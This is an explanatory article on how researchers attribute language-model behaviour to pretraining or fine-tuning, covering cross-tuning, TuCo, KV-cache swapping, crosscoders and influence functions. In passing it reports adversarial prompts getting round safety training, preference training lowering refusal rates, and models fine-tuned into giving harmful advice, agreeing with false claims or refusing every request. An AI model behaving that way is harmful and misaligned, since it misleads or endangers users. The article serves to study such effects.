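Checkpoints from one model can't show whether a different base model would have turned out the same way after the same fine-tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this with a method they call cross-tuning. They wanted to know where models get cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment like those psychologists have found in people. The experiment had four steps:

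1. Choose two base models whose original fine-tuning data is public. They used OLMo 7B, which Ai2 had fine-tuned on a collection called Tülu 2, and Google's T5 11B, which had its own fine-tuned version based on Flan.
2. Fine-tune each base model on both collections, using three random seeds for each combination. A seed sets the order of the training examples and the adapter's starting values. This produces 12 models.
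3. Measure 32 biases in each model by comparing its answers to a neutral question and a slanted one. To test anchoring, for example, they asked what share of a budget to allocate, with or without first asking whether it should be more than 74%. Scores range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias.
4. Treat each model's scores as a vector, and check whether the vectors are more alike among models with the same pretraining or among models with the same fine-tuning data.

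They measured the similarity within groups with the silhouette score. For each model, a is its average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to those in the other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average of s over all the models is close to 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 if they overlap. Itzhak and colleagues calculated this average first with one score per bias, then with separate scores for 200 scenarios per bias. They repeated the analysis on six models that other teams had fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on either Tülu 2 or ShareGPT, a set of ChatGPT conversations.

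| Models grouped by | OLMo and T5, by bias | OLMo and T5, by scenario | Llama 2 and Mistral, by scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| Fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping by pretrained model gives the higher score every time. The clearest example is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. With valid arguments, OLMo's average score was −0.20 after training on Tülu 2 and −0.23 after Flan. T5's average scores were 0.08 and 0.10, respectively.

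### How much cross-tuning proves

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases, but all these scores are close to zero. In the version with one score per bias, two models with the same pretraining were on average only 11% closer than two with different pretraining. The figure for fine-tuning data was 4%. The replication is suggestive, but six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so any particular split has a one-in-ten chance of scoring highest by luck.

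OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, and the researchers attributed the effects of all these differences to pretraining. Llama 2 and Mistral are more alike, which makes the replication useful despite its small size. The adapters may have limited how much fine-tuning could change the models, and the researchers used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. Both choices could have made the fine-tuning data look less important than it is.

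The result also depends on which datasets the researchers compared. Neither Tülu 2 nor Flan was designed to change cognitive biases. Swapping the bank's warm fine-tuning examples for dry ones could easily change how sympathetic its assistant sounds more than swapping the base model would.

Training randomness is another reason for caution, because an investigator who fine-tunes a model once on each dataset could easily mistake a difference between seeds for an effect of the data. When Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo on Tülu 2 with three seeds, its scores for status quo bias (a preference for leaving things as they are) were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27, while its accuracy on a general knowledge test barely changed. Averaging over the three seeds helped, but the averages still matched the original fine-tuned models on only about two thirds of the biases.

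Pretraining also uses a random seed, and cross-tuning used only one pretraining run per model. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model on a new geometry task, using cities from either the Americas or the rest of the world. On questions that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, even though the models had similar losses at the end of pretraining. For most of the models they checked, changing the fine-tuning seed had a much smaller effect. So a trait that persists through different fine-tuning may come from the random seed of one pretraining run rather than from the corpus.

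Two checkpoints can also behave alike and still respond differently to further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a partly pretrained OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters and trained one copy on another 500 million tokens of ordinary web text and a second copy on the same amount of text about safety. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. Identical preference training then reduced the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and 24.0 in the safety-text copy.

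Comparing checkpoints would lead someone to attribute the whole loss to preference training, although the size of the loss depended on extra text from two stages earlier. That text had almost no effect when it was a tiny fraction of what the model had already seen, so its effect may be weaker in fully pretrained models.

### Elicited or taught

When fine-tuning changes a behavior, it may have elicited something the base model already had or taught the model something new. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that either can be true when the base model scores zero.

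One way to tell is to give the base model many attempts. Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 1% of the time looks incapable after one attempt, but has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 128.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how many problems models solved within a given number of attempts before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. To rule out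 lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 school problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. By contrast, training on a stronger model's written reasoning increased the number of problems solved at every number of attempts.

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own models in *Echo Chamber*, so they could trace the source more directly. They mixed in three sets of mathematics problems whose solutions had recognizable formats, two in code and one in ordinary language. Reinforcement learning soon made the models use one format almost exclusively. In one model with 150 million parameters, one format rose from 28% of answers to nearly all of them, although a second format had started at 62%. Doubling the amount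 of the second format in pretraining made it dominant instead, even though its answers were less accurate. Models with 1 billion parameters tended to end up with ordinary language. The formats came from pretraining, and reinforcement learning changed how often the models used each one.

Later experiments found that reinforcement learning can do more than this. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied it directly to early checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, and scores improved with both one attempt and 32. When they did supervised fine-tuning first, reinforcement learning raised the score for one attempt but lowered it for 32. They attribute this narrowing to supervised fine-tuning, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues found the same narrowing in mathematics after applying reinforcement learning directly to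 base models. Part of the disagreement may come from the number of attempts, since 32 may be too few for a base model to catch up. The same limit applies to *KARL* (2026), in which a trained search agent did better with two attempts than the original model did with 16.

The difficulty of the task explains more of the disagreement. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on arithmetic problems with two to ten steps. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems of that length, but it did on longer problems when the training used problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the base model could occasionally solve. The models couldn't transfer their skills to a new setting if it made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but they could if it made up 1%.

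A model can also have every skill a task requires but be unable to combine them. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that reinforcement learning failed on small models that had mastered each step but never produced a complete solution, because there was nothing to reward. A modest amount of supervised training on combined steps solved the problem. Here, pretraining supplied the steps and fine-tuning taught the model to combine them, so the behavior can't be attributed to either one alone.

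Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much information fine-tuning adds. Their measure, excess description length, compares the loss on each new training example with the final model's loss on test examples:

EDL = Σᵢ [loss on example i before training on it − final test loss]

Suppose the loss falls steadily from 2.2 bits per answer to 0.2. If this takes 10 examples, the total is about 10 bits, which suggests that the model only needed to be shown which of its abilities to use. If it takes 10,000 examples, the total is about 10,000 bits, which suggests that fine-tuning taught the model something new. Learning the answer format can inflate the early losses, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

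| Test | Result if elicited | Result if taught |
|---|---|---|
| Sample the base model many times in a format it can follow | The behavior appears occasionally | It never appears, although the finished model shows it often |
| Vary the amount of fine-tuning | A few examples are enough | The behavior keeps improving over thousands of examples |
| Fine-tune on data that lacks the behavior | It can still appear | It appears only with data that contains it |

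Whether a base model already has an ability is a matter of degree. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) estimates the length of the shortest program that makes a model perform well on a task. Pretrained models often needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes, but after post-training less than a kilobyte was enough. An ability is present in the base model only in a weak sense if it takes a gigabyte of instructions to bring out.

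Drawing many samples from the base model would reveal little about where the bank's phrase came from. "Your feelings are valid" is four common words, and almost any base model will write them eventually. But fine-tuning could have taught the model the habit of saying them to a customer with a blocked card. If a model fine-tuned on warm examples that never use the phrase still writes it in most replies, fine-tuning elicited the wording along with the warmth.

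## Measuring fine-tuning's part in a single response

Comparing checkpoints shows how fine-tuning changed a model's behavior over many replies, but the bank's customer has only one. The simplest way to measure fine-tuning's effect on that reply is to give her prompt to both the assistant and its base model and compare the probabilities they assign to the same words. If the assistant gives "Your feelings are valid" a probability of 0.6 and the base model gives it 0.006, fine-tuning made the phrase 100 times as likely after this prompt.

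This comparison covers only the output. Researchers have developed ways to measure how fine-tuning changed the model's internal processing of a prompt. Most of these methods require the weights of both models.

### Tuning Contribution

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, express fine-tuning's part in a response as a percentage, which they call the Tuning Contribution. A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same layers with different weights, so an investigator can give both versions of a layer the same input and compare what they add to the residual stream. The calculation has five steps:

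1. Run the fine-tuned model on the prompt and save the residual stream as it enters each layer.
2. Give each saved state to the same layer of the base model. The output is that layer's pretraining component.
3. Subtract this from the fine-tuned layer's output. The difference is the fine-tuning component.
4. At the last token of the prompt, add up the pretraining components of all the layers to get P, and the fine-tuning components to get F.
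5. Compare the sizes of the two sums:

TuCo = ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖)

The bars stand for the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If F has a norm of 30 and P has a norm of 270, TuCo is 30/300, or 10%. Calculating TuCo takes about as long as running the model twice.

The result covers only the first token of the reply. An investigator would have to repeat the calculation for every token to cover the whole reply.

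### Scaling the fine-tuning component

To check that the fine-tuning component affects behavior, Nuti and colleagues made it larger or smaller at every layer while the model ran:

new state = old state + pretraining component + α × fine-tuning component

Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 would give the base model. The researchers tried values from 0.75 to 1.25 on nine open models with up to 13 billion parameters. They tested the models on 23 sets of yes-or-no questions about personality, politics and religion, and on a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

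Raising α to 1.25 increased Llama 2 13B's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. When the researchers chose the α that most increased agreement with each set of statements, agreement on held-out questions rose by an average of 1.6% to 5.2%, depending on the model. Choosing the α that most reduced agreement lowered it by 2.8% to 25.2%. Choosing the best α for each subject raised knowledge scores by an average of 1.0% to 2.7%.

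These results show that the fine-tuning component as a whole affects a model's answers, but not that a response with a TuCo of 20% depends twice as much on fine-tuning as one with a TuCo of 10%. Nuti and colleagues infer that Christian beliefs are strongly represented in Llama 2's fine-tuning data. That doesn't follow, because fine-tuning may instead have brought out a tendency from pretraining or made the model more likely to answer "yes".

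Scaling may be more useful to the bank than TuCo itself. If the phrase appears in 60% of replies at the normal setting and 20% when α is 0.75, the investigator has measured an effect on the behavior she cares about.

In another check, Nuti and colleagues compared chats with extracts from web pages. TuCo should be higher for chats, since they resemble the fine-tuning data more closely. The probability that a random chat had a higher TuCo than a random web extract (the AUC) was between 0.89 and 1.0 for eight models and 0.63 for the ninth, Zephyr Gemma 7B. The test can't separate the effect of the chats' content from the effect of their format. TuCo also tended to be lower when adversarial prompts got around a model's safety training than when they failed.

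### What the percentage doesn't measure

TuCo is a ratio of sizes. A large change to the residual stream may have no effect on later processing, while a small change can be enough to replace one word with another. A TuCo of 10% therefore doesn't mean that fine-tuning caused 10% of the reply, or that the reply would have been 90% the same without it.

The pretraining component also differs from what the base model would have computed, because the base layers receive states from the fine-tuned model. In a simplified version of an example from Nuti and colleagues, a model has two layers and a residual stream that is a single number, starting at 0. The base model's first layer adds 1, and its second adds a copy of whatever number it receives. Fine-tuning changes the first layer to add 2 and the second to add nothing.

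| | State entering the layer | Base layer adds | Fine-tuned layer adds | Fine-tuning component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Sum | | 3 | 2 | −1 |

TuCo is 1/(3 + 1), or 25%. But the base model alone would go from 0 to 1 to 2, and the fine-tuned model also ends at 2, so fine-tuning changed the steps but not the result. The pretraining sum of 3 matches neither model's final state because the second base layer received 2 as its input, whereas in the base model it would have received 1.

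TuCo can also be zero when fine-tuning changes the output. Suppose fine-tuning makes the first layer add 2 instead of 1, leaves the copying layer alone, and makes a third layer subtract 1 instead of adding nothing. The fine-tuning components are 1, 0 and −1, which sum to zero, so TuCo is zero. But the fine-tuned model ends at 3 and the base model at 2, because the copying layer doubled the first layer's extra 1 before the third layer subtracted 1.

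Nuti and colleagues proved that the two models' final states must be close if the ratio stays small after every layer, although their limit on the distance grows exponentially with the number of layers. TuCo uses only the ratio after the last layer, so that the shares for pretraining and fine-tuning add up to 100%. This makes TuCo easier to interpret, but a small value doesn't guarantee that the final states are close.

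The alternative is to compare only the final states of the two models. Nuti and colleagues tried both measures on Llama 2 7B, using prompts with a series of questions, each answered "No", followed by a harmless question about the weather. As they added examples, the difference between the final states initially fell while TuCo rose. They interpret the rise in TuCo as more internal activity from fine-tuning. The final states are more relevant to whether fine-tuning changed the reply, and here they suggest that the examples made the two models more alike.

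### Swapping the stored prompt

Fine-tuning can change a reply by changing how the model processes the prompt or how it writes the answer. Researchers can separate these effects by swapping the KV cache. For every token, each attention layer computes a key, which helps determine how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. The cache stores these keys and values so that the prompt doesn't have to be reprocessed for each new token. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens can influence later ones only through the cache.

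Loos and Eberle (*KV-Cache Patching*, 2026) used adapters to fine-tune three assistants with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks. They had the fine-tuned model process a prompt, then gave its key-value cache to the original model, which wrote the reply. They also did the reverse. If the original model shows the new behavior when it uses the fine-tuned model's cache, that cache is sufficient for the behavior. If the fine-tuned model loses the behavior when it uses the original model's cache, the behavior depends on the fine-tuned model's own cache.

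| Fine-tuned behavior | Original assistant with the fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model with the original cache |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions: answering in German, using only lowercase, refusing every request, reasoning step by step when told not to | Mostly shows the behavior | Mostly loses it |
| Dispositions: harmful attitudes learned from bad advice, agreeing with false claims | Often shows it, especially when the swap includes the last token of the prompt | Mostly loses it |
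| Capabilities: extracting data in a special format, parsing sentences, transcribing pronunciation | Rarely shows it, apart from some pronunciation | Mostly keeps it |

Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave harmful answers to 7.2% of unrelated questions. The original assistant gave no harmful answers on its own, but it gave them to 4.8% of the questions when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the reply.

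The difference between conventions and capabilities resembles the one between elicited and taught behavior. The original assistants can already write in German when asked, so the swapped cache may work much like an instruction. But they had never seen the special data format, and the cache wasn't enough for them to produce it. Loos and Eberle note that other researchers have built caches that improve a model's reasoning, so this limit applies to the caches that ordinary fine-tuning produces, not to all caches.

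Swapping caches can reveal an ability that a normal test misses. Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, gave versions of a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters), a long list of records and asked for the value that matched a key. The base model usually restated the question and scored 0%. When it used the post-trained model's cache, it scored 91% on lists of about 2,000 tokens, with no change to its weights. The prompt included an instruction to return only the value, so the borrowed cache contained the post-trained model's processing of both that instruction and the records. The base model could evidently find the values, so it scored zero because of how it responded.

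Tao and colleagues also swapped caches between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a later update. Some of the updated model's answers began with the same token whichever cache it used, but then differed in content or length. An investigator who calculates TuCo only for the first token of a reply could miss such differences.

### Why the system prompt and template matter most

Loos and Eberle also extended the swap one token at a time to find which parts of the prompt carried the behavior. In Qwen2.5 7B, much of the effect came from the system prompt and the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's message from the reply. The user's message usually added little. Qwen3.5 4B had no system prompt in these tests, and for conventions and dispositions nearly all the effect came from the last few template tokens before the reply.

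These tokens were identical in every fine-tuning example. Qwen2.5's system prompt describes the model as a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud and doesn't mention German. But the prompt preceded every German answer in training, so the model could learn to process those words in a way that leads to German.

This complicates the prompt tests described earlier. If all the bank's fine-tuning examples began with the same system prompt, removing that prompt might make "Your feelings are valid" disappear even though nothing in the prompt asks for sympathy. The investigator could then wrongly blame the prompt's wording. To check, she can give the same system prompt to the model from before the warm fine-tuning. If the phrase is rare there, the prompt alone isn't enough to produce it.

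Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained separate copies of two models on the same behavior, such as mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts. Some copies mentioned goblins only under the prompt they had trained with, while others did so under many prompts. The researchers then replaced a fine-tuned model's internal states at one layer with those of the original model. In copies that showed the behavior under only one prompt, replacing the states at the system prompt and the start of the user's turn substantially reduced it. In a copy trained with "You are a helpful assistant", which mentioned goblins under many prompts, replacing the states at the template tokens just before the reply had more effect.

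The training method also affects where a behavior comes from. Loos and Eberle's fine-tuned Qwen2.5 stopped answering in German when it used the original cache, but only if the learning rate (the size of each training step) had been at most 0.00001. At ten times that rate, it still answered in German 64% of the time. Training all the weights instead of an adapter had a similar effect at much lower learning rates. So the results for these lightly trained adapters may not apply to a commercial assistant, which goes through far more fine-tuning.

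### Finding out what fine-tuning changed

An investigator may have both models but not know what the fine-tuning was for. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that comparing the models' internal states on unrelated text can reveal it:

1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and record their states at a middle layer for the first five tokens.
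2. Subtract the original model's states from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences at each position.
3. Convert each average difference into the words it makes most likely.
4. Steer the fine-tuned model with the difference, as with a persona vector, while it answers ordinary questions.

One model was trained only on sequences of numbers that gave it a preference for cats. Reading those sequences would not have revealed the preference, but the differences pointed to "cat" and "kitty". For a model trained on risky financial advice, the differences pointed to "stocks" and "investments".

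The researchers gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. With five test questions per model, it identified the general subject or purpose in 91% of cases. Without the results, it succeeded in only 39%, even with 50 questions per model. The fine-tuned models had 1 to 32 billion parameters.

The method works best when the fine-tuning data is all about one subject. It revealed little or no trace of the broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. Adding one sample of ordinary pretraining text for every ten fine-tuning samples considerably weakened the traces of narrow fine-tuning, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. A narrow final round of training can also hide the effects of earlier training. When the researchers compared fine-tuned assistants with their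 base models, the narrow subject was still about as easy to identify, even though the difference also included the effects of all the earlier post-training.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method that compares only the scores the original and fine-tuned models give to possible next tokens, and doesn't need their internal states. At each position in a collection of ordinary text, it lists the tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then counts which tokens appear on the most lists. When the fine-tuning data was mixed with pretraining text, this method found more relevant words than comparing internal states did at every ratio tested, including two parts pretraining text to one part fine-tuning data.

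In the bank's case, either method might produce words such as "feelings" or "valid" if the fine-tuning for warmth was narrow enough. Those words would suggest what the fine-tuning promoted in general, but the investigator would still have to test whether it affected the model's reply to the customer.

### Crosscoders

Differences between the base and fine-tuned models' internal states can also mix several changes together. A crosscoder tries to separate them by describing both models' states with one shared list of features, such as a feature for refusing a request. Each feature has a separate direction in each model, and only a few features are active at a time. If a feature's direction has near-zero length in the base model, the feature seems to exist only in the fine-tuned one.

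Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that a crosscoder can make a feature seem to belong only to the chat model when it doesn't. The original training method penalized the length of the directions, which could shrink a feature to zero in the base model even though the base model used it. It could also represent the same concept with different features in the two models. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the features that seemed to be chat-only were errors of these kinds. Keeping a fixed number of the strongest features, instead of penalizing length, removed most of the errors.

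About 40% of the remaining chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens. When the researchers gave the chat model the base model's states everywhere except at those tokens, its predictions for the first few words of a reply stayed much closer to normal than when they replaced all its states. The two models also differed over three times as much in those first words as over the whole reply. Fine-tuning may therefore especially affect how a reply opens, which is where the bank's phrase appears.

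Standard crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning, because capturing a rare change does little to improve their description of the models' states. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a training goal that rewards describing the difference between the two models. This method found relevant features in all ten fine-tuned models tested, and steering with those features changed the models' behavior. It performed about as well as the simpler method of activation differences.

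Even a correctly identified chat-only feature may have existed before fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their crosscoders can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an existing one that has become active on different text. If the bank's investigator finds a feature for validating people's feelings, she still won't know whether the warm fine-tuning created it or changed when it becomes active.

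## Estimating the effect of training examples with influence functions

Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version can show that fine-tuning changed a reply, but not which training examples changed it. Testing each of OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning examples by retraining the model without it would take 2.27 million training runs. An influence function estimates the result of each run from the finished model, without retraining. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Frank Hampel's 1974 work in statistics, and its use on neural networks to Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang in 2017.

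The calculation requires both the model's weights and the training examples.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose training finds the weights θ that minimize the average loss over n examples. Now give one example, z, some extra weight ε, so that training minimizes

average loss(θ) + ε · loss(z, θ)

Setting ε to −1/n cancels z's share of the average, which is the same as removing it. The derivation has four steps:

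1. At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero.
2. When ε changes, the weights must move so that the gradient stays zero. This gives H · (dθ/dε) + ∇loss(z) = 0, where ∇ means "gradient of". H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how quickly the gradient changes as each weight changes, which is the curvature of the loss.
3. Solving for the movement of the weights gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇loss(z).
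4. Multiplying by −1/n gives the effect of removing z on the weights. Multiplying that by the gradient of the loss on a query q gives the effect on the query:

change in loss(q) ≈ (1/n) ∇loss(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇loss(z)

In the bank example, the query is the customer's prompt followed by the assistant's reply, and its loss is the reply's negative log-probability. A positive score means that removing z would make the reply less likely.

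For example, the average of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4, which is the θ that minimizes the average of ½(θ − z)² over the four numbers. The gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and H is 1. The formula estimates that removing the 10 changes θ by ¼ × (−6) = −1.5, from 4 to 2.5. The actual new θ is 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3.

The estimate has the right direction but is only three quarters of the true change, because θ follows the curve (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε) as ε changes, while the formula extends a straight line from the slope at ε = 0. For an average of n numbers, the true change is n/(n − 1) times the estimate, so with 1,000 numbers the error is about 0.1%. The error grows when we remove several examples at once. Adding the separate estimated changes for removing the 3 and the 10 to the original average of 4 gives 2.75, but the average of the remaining numbers, 1 and 2, is 1.5.

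The Hessian matters more when there are many weights, because it can change which examples rank highest. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 100 in the direction for ordinary customer-service English, which appears throughout the training data, and 1 in the direction for sympathy. The bank's reply has a gradient of 10 for customer-service English and 1 for sympathy. A page about card fees has gradients of 10 and 0, and a counseling page has 0 and 5. Multiplying each page's gradients by the reply's and adding the products gives the fees page a score of 100 and the counseling page 5. Dividing each product by the curvature in its direction before adding gives the fees page 1 and the counseling page 5. The fees page drops because many other examples contain the same kind of English, so removing one would change little.

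### What the formula estimates for a neural network

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, where the gradient is zero, although developers usually stop training a language model before that point. It also assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction, but a neural network's loss is flat in many directions and curves downward in some. The influence score divides by the curvature in each direction, so a curvature of 0.01 multiplies that direction's part of the score by 100, and a curvature of −0.01 also reverses its sign.

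To deal with this, researchers replace the Hessian with a similar matrix that never has negative curvature, usually the Gauss-Newton matrix, and add a small constant called damping. With damping of 0.1, a curvature of 0.01 multiplies that part of the score by about 9 instead of 100. But Juhan Bae and others showed in 2022 that these changes move the estimate away from the effect of retraining.

The adjusted formula describes a different experiment, in which we start from the finished model, give z slightly less weight and let the model's parameters adjust, with penalties for changing its outputs on the training data and for moving the parameters far. This is closer to partly removing an example's influence from the current model than to training a model without it. The difference matters to a customer who wants to know whether she would have received the phrase if the company had never used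 a particular example.

### Approximating the curvature

The larger of the two models in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments has only 356 million parameters, but its Hessian has about 127 quadrillion entries. Nobody can store or invert a matrix that large, so researchers approximate it.

Gradient similarity, the method that needs the least compute, leaves out the Hessian and compares the gradients of the query and the training example. A gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so researchers usually compress it with a random projection, multiplying it by a random matrix in a way that approximately preserves the similarities between gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues kept 4,096 numbers for each weight matrix. Investigators can store the compressed gradients of all the training examples and reuse them for each new query.

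TrackStar, which Google researchers developed for pretraining data, estimates the curvature by measuring which directions appear most often in the compressed gradients. It also gives less weight to directions that are especially common among the queries, such as those from a shared question template. This requires one additional pass through the training data.

K-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer separately. The gradient of a layer's weights depends on the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. K-FAC assumes that these vary independently, so it can replace one huge matrix with two smaller ones. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full matrix would have about 17.6 trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have 17.8 million in total. EK-FAC makes another pass through the data to correct the sizes of the curvatures. In a small test by Sindlinger and colleagues,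 the correction barely changed the rankings, so they used K-FAC for their main experiments.

### Following the training run

Another group of methods avoids the assumption that training reached a minimum by following the run step by step, which researchers call unrolling. If training used z at step s and ended at step T, leaving z out of that step changes the weights slightly, and every later step changes the size and direction of that difference. In the simplest version,

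change in loss(q) ≈ η_s ∇loss(q)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) ∇loss(z)

where η is the learning rate at each step, I is the identity matrix, and H is the Hessian at that step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each step keeps 80% of the difference, so after ten more steps only 11% of it is left. The formula can therefore account for when the model saw an example, which the standard influence function ignores.

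SOURCE reduces the computation needed for unrolling by dividing training into segments and using a few checkpoints from each. MAGIC replays the whole run and backpropagates the query's final loss through every training step. Besides the finished model, these methods need records from training, such as checkpoints or the order of the training data.

Many unrolling formulas assume that training used plain gradient descent, but nearly all modern models use AdamW. AdamW adjusts the step size for each weight and carries over some of the movement from earlier steps. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) develops a version for AdamW and compares its scores with the results of retraining without each example. For GPT-2 with a low learning rate, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.48 to 0.84, where 1 means the same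 order and 0 means unrelated orders.

The learning rate also had a large effect. For Llama 3.2 1B, the correlation was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate tested and 0.28 at a rate 12 times higher. Errors also built up over the steps that followed an example, so estimates tend to be worse for examples from early in training. Pretraining is a particularly difficult case because it has far more steps than these experiments.

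In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the accuracy and speed of several methods. They continued training three models on 512 short passages from Wikipedia, then repeated the run 50 times from the same starting weights, leaving out a different passage each time. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's scores and the true effects of leaving passages out, measured on 64 test passages. The times are for scoring all 64 test passages on one high-end processor.

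| Method | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Qwen2.5 1.5B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | 0.52 (34 seconds) | 0.33 (5 minutes) | 0.37 (6 minutes) |
| EK-FAC | 0.66 (17 seconds) | 0.43 (7 minutes) | 0.40 (57 minutes) |
| SOURCE | 0.77 (14 minutes) | 0.28 (8 hours) | Ran out of disk space |
| MAGIC | 0.83 (21 minutes) | Ran out of memory | Ran out of memory |
| AdamW unrolling, all weights | 0.85 (19 minutes) | Ran out of memory | Ran out of memory |
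| AdamW unrolling, sample of weights | 0.76 (28 seconds) | 0.64 (2 minutes) | 0.63 (3 minutes) |

The conditions favored unrolling because training lasted only 16 steps at a low learning rate. Three of the researchers had also helped develop the AdamW method. The running times also depend heavily on the software. On Qwen2.5, another library took ten times as long to run EK-FAC and got almost the same correlation.

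### How researchers test the scores

Repeating a training run without one example is a clean test of that example's effect because everything else stays the same. Deng and colleagues found that the remaining noise, from rounding and how processors schedule calculations, was small compared with the errors of the methods. But the test only covers one run, and the example's effect could change with a new random seed.

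If each training run uses a new random seed, the effect of a single example is usually too small to detect. Suppose the log-probability of the bank's reply has a standard deviation of 0.1 between seeds, and removing one example lowers the average log-probability by 0.001. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 157,000 runs with the example and as many without it.

The effects of larger changes to the data are easier to measure. To calculate the linear datamodeling score, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data. For each subset, they add up the influence scores of its examples to predict the model's output, then calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. This tests how well influence scores predict outputs for typical mixtures of data, but it can miss the effect of removing every copy of a fact, as ContextCite's random deletions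 can.

Researchers can also remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain the model and check whether the behavior weakens. This test comes closest to answering the bank's question, but it doesn't show whether removing a different set of examples would have had a larger effect.

The tests that need the least compute don't require retraining the model. Researchers choose facts the model states correctly and check whether the influence method ranks documents containing those facts near the top. They often compare the results with those of BM25, a keyword search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Sindlinger and colleagues report that TrackStar's developers found in 2025 that BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact. BM25 doesn't use the model, so it would return the same passages even for a model that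 had never been trained on them.

A method can do badly on this test and still estimate influence correctly. The model may have learned the fact mostly from other text, and a passage that never states the fact may still have made the answer more likely. A fair retrieval test needs evidence that the model learned the fact from the passages the method is supposed to find.

### An experiment with removed data

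Sindlinger and colleagues provided that evidence in November 2026 by training models with and without particular text. They used GPT-2-type models and between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. The experiment had three steps:

1. Remove the sentences that contain a grammatical pattern or support a fact, and train a second model on what remains.
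2. Give both models pairs of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself." Keep the pairs for which only the model trained on all the data prefers the correct sentence.
3. Score a sample of about five million training sentences for each pair, and check how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences are among those removed in step 1.

To focus on the pattern itself, they subtracted each training sentence's influence on the incorrect sentence from its influence on the correct one. The table shows results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The last three columns give the average share of the top ten that came from the removed sentences.

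| Pattern | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy after removal | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars," not "There are all cars" | 98% | 91% | 77% | 78% | 86% |
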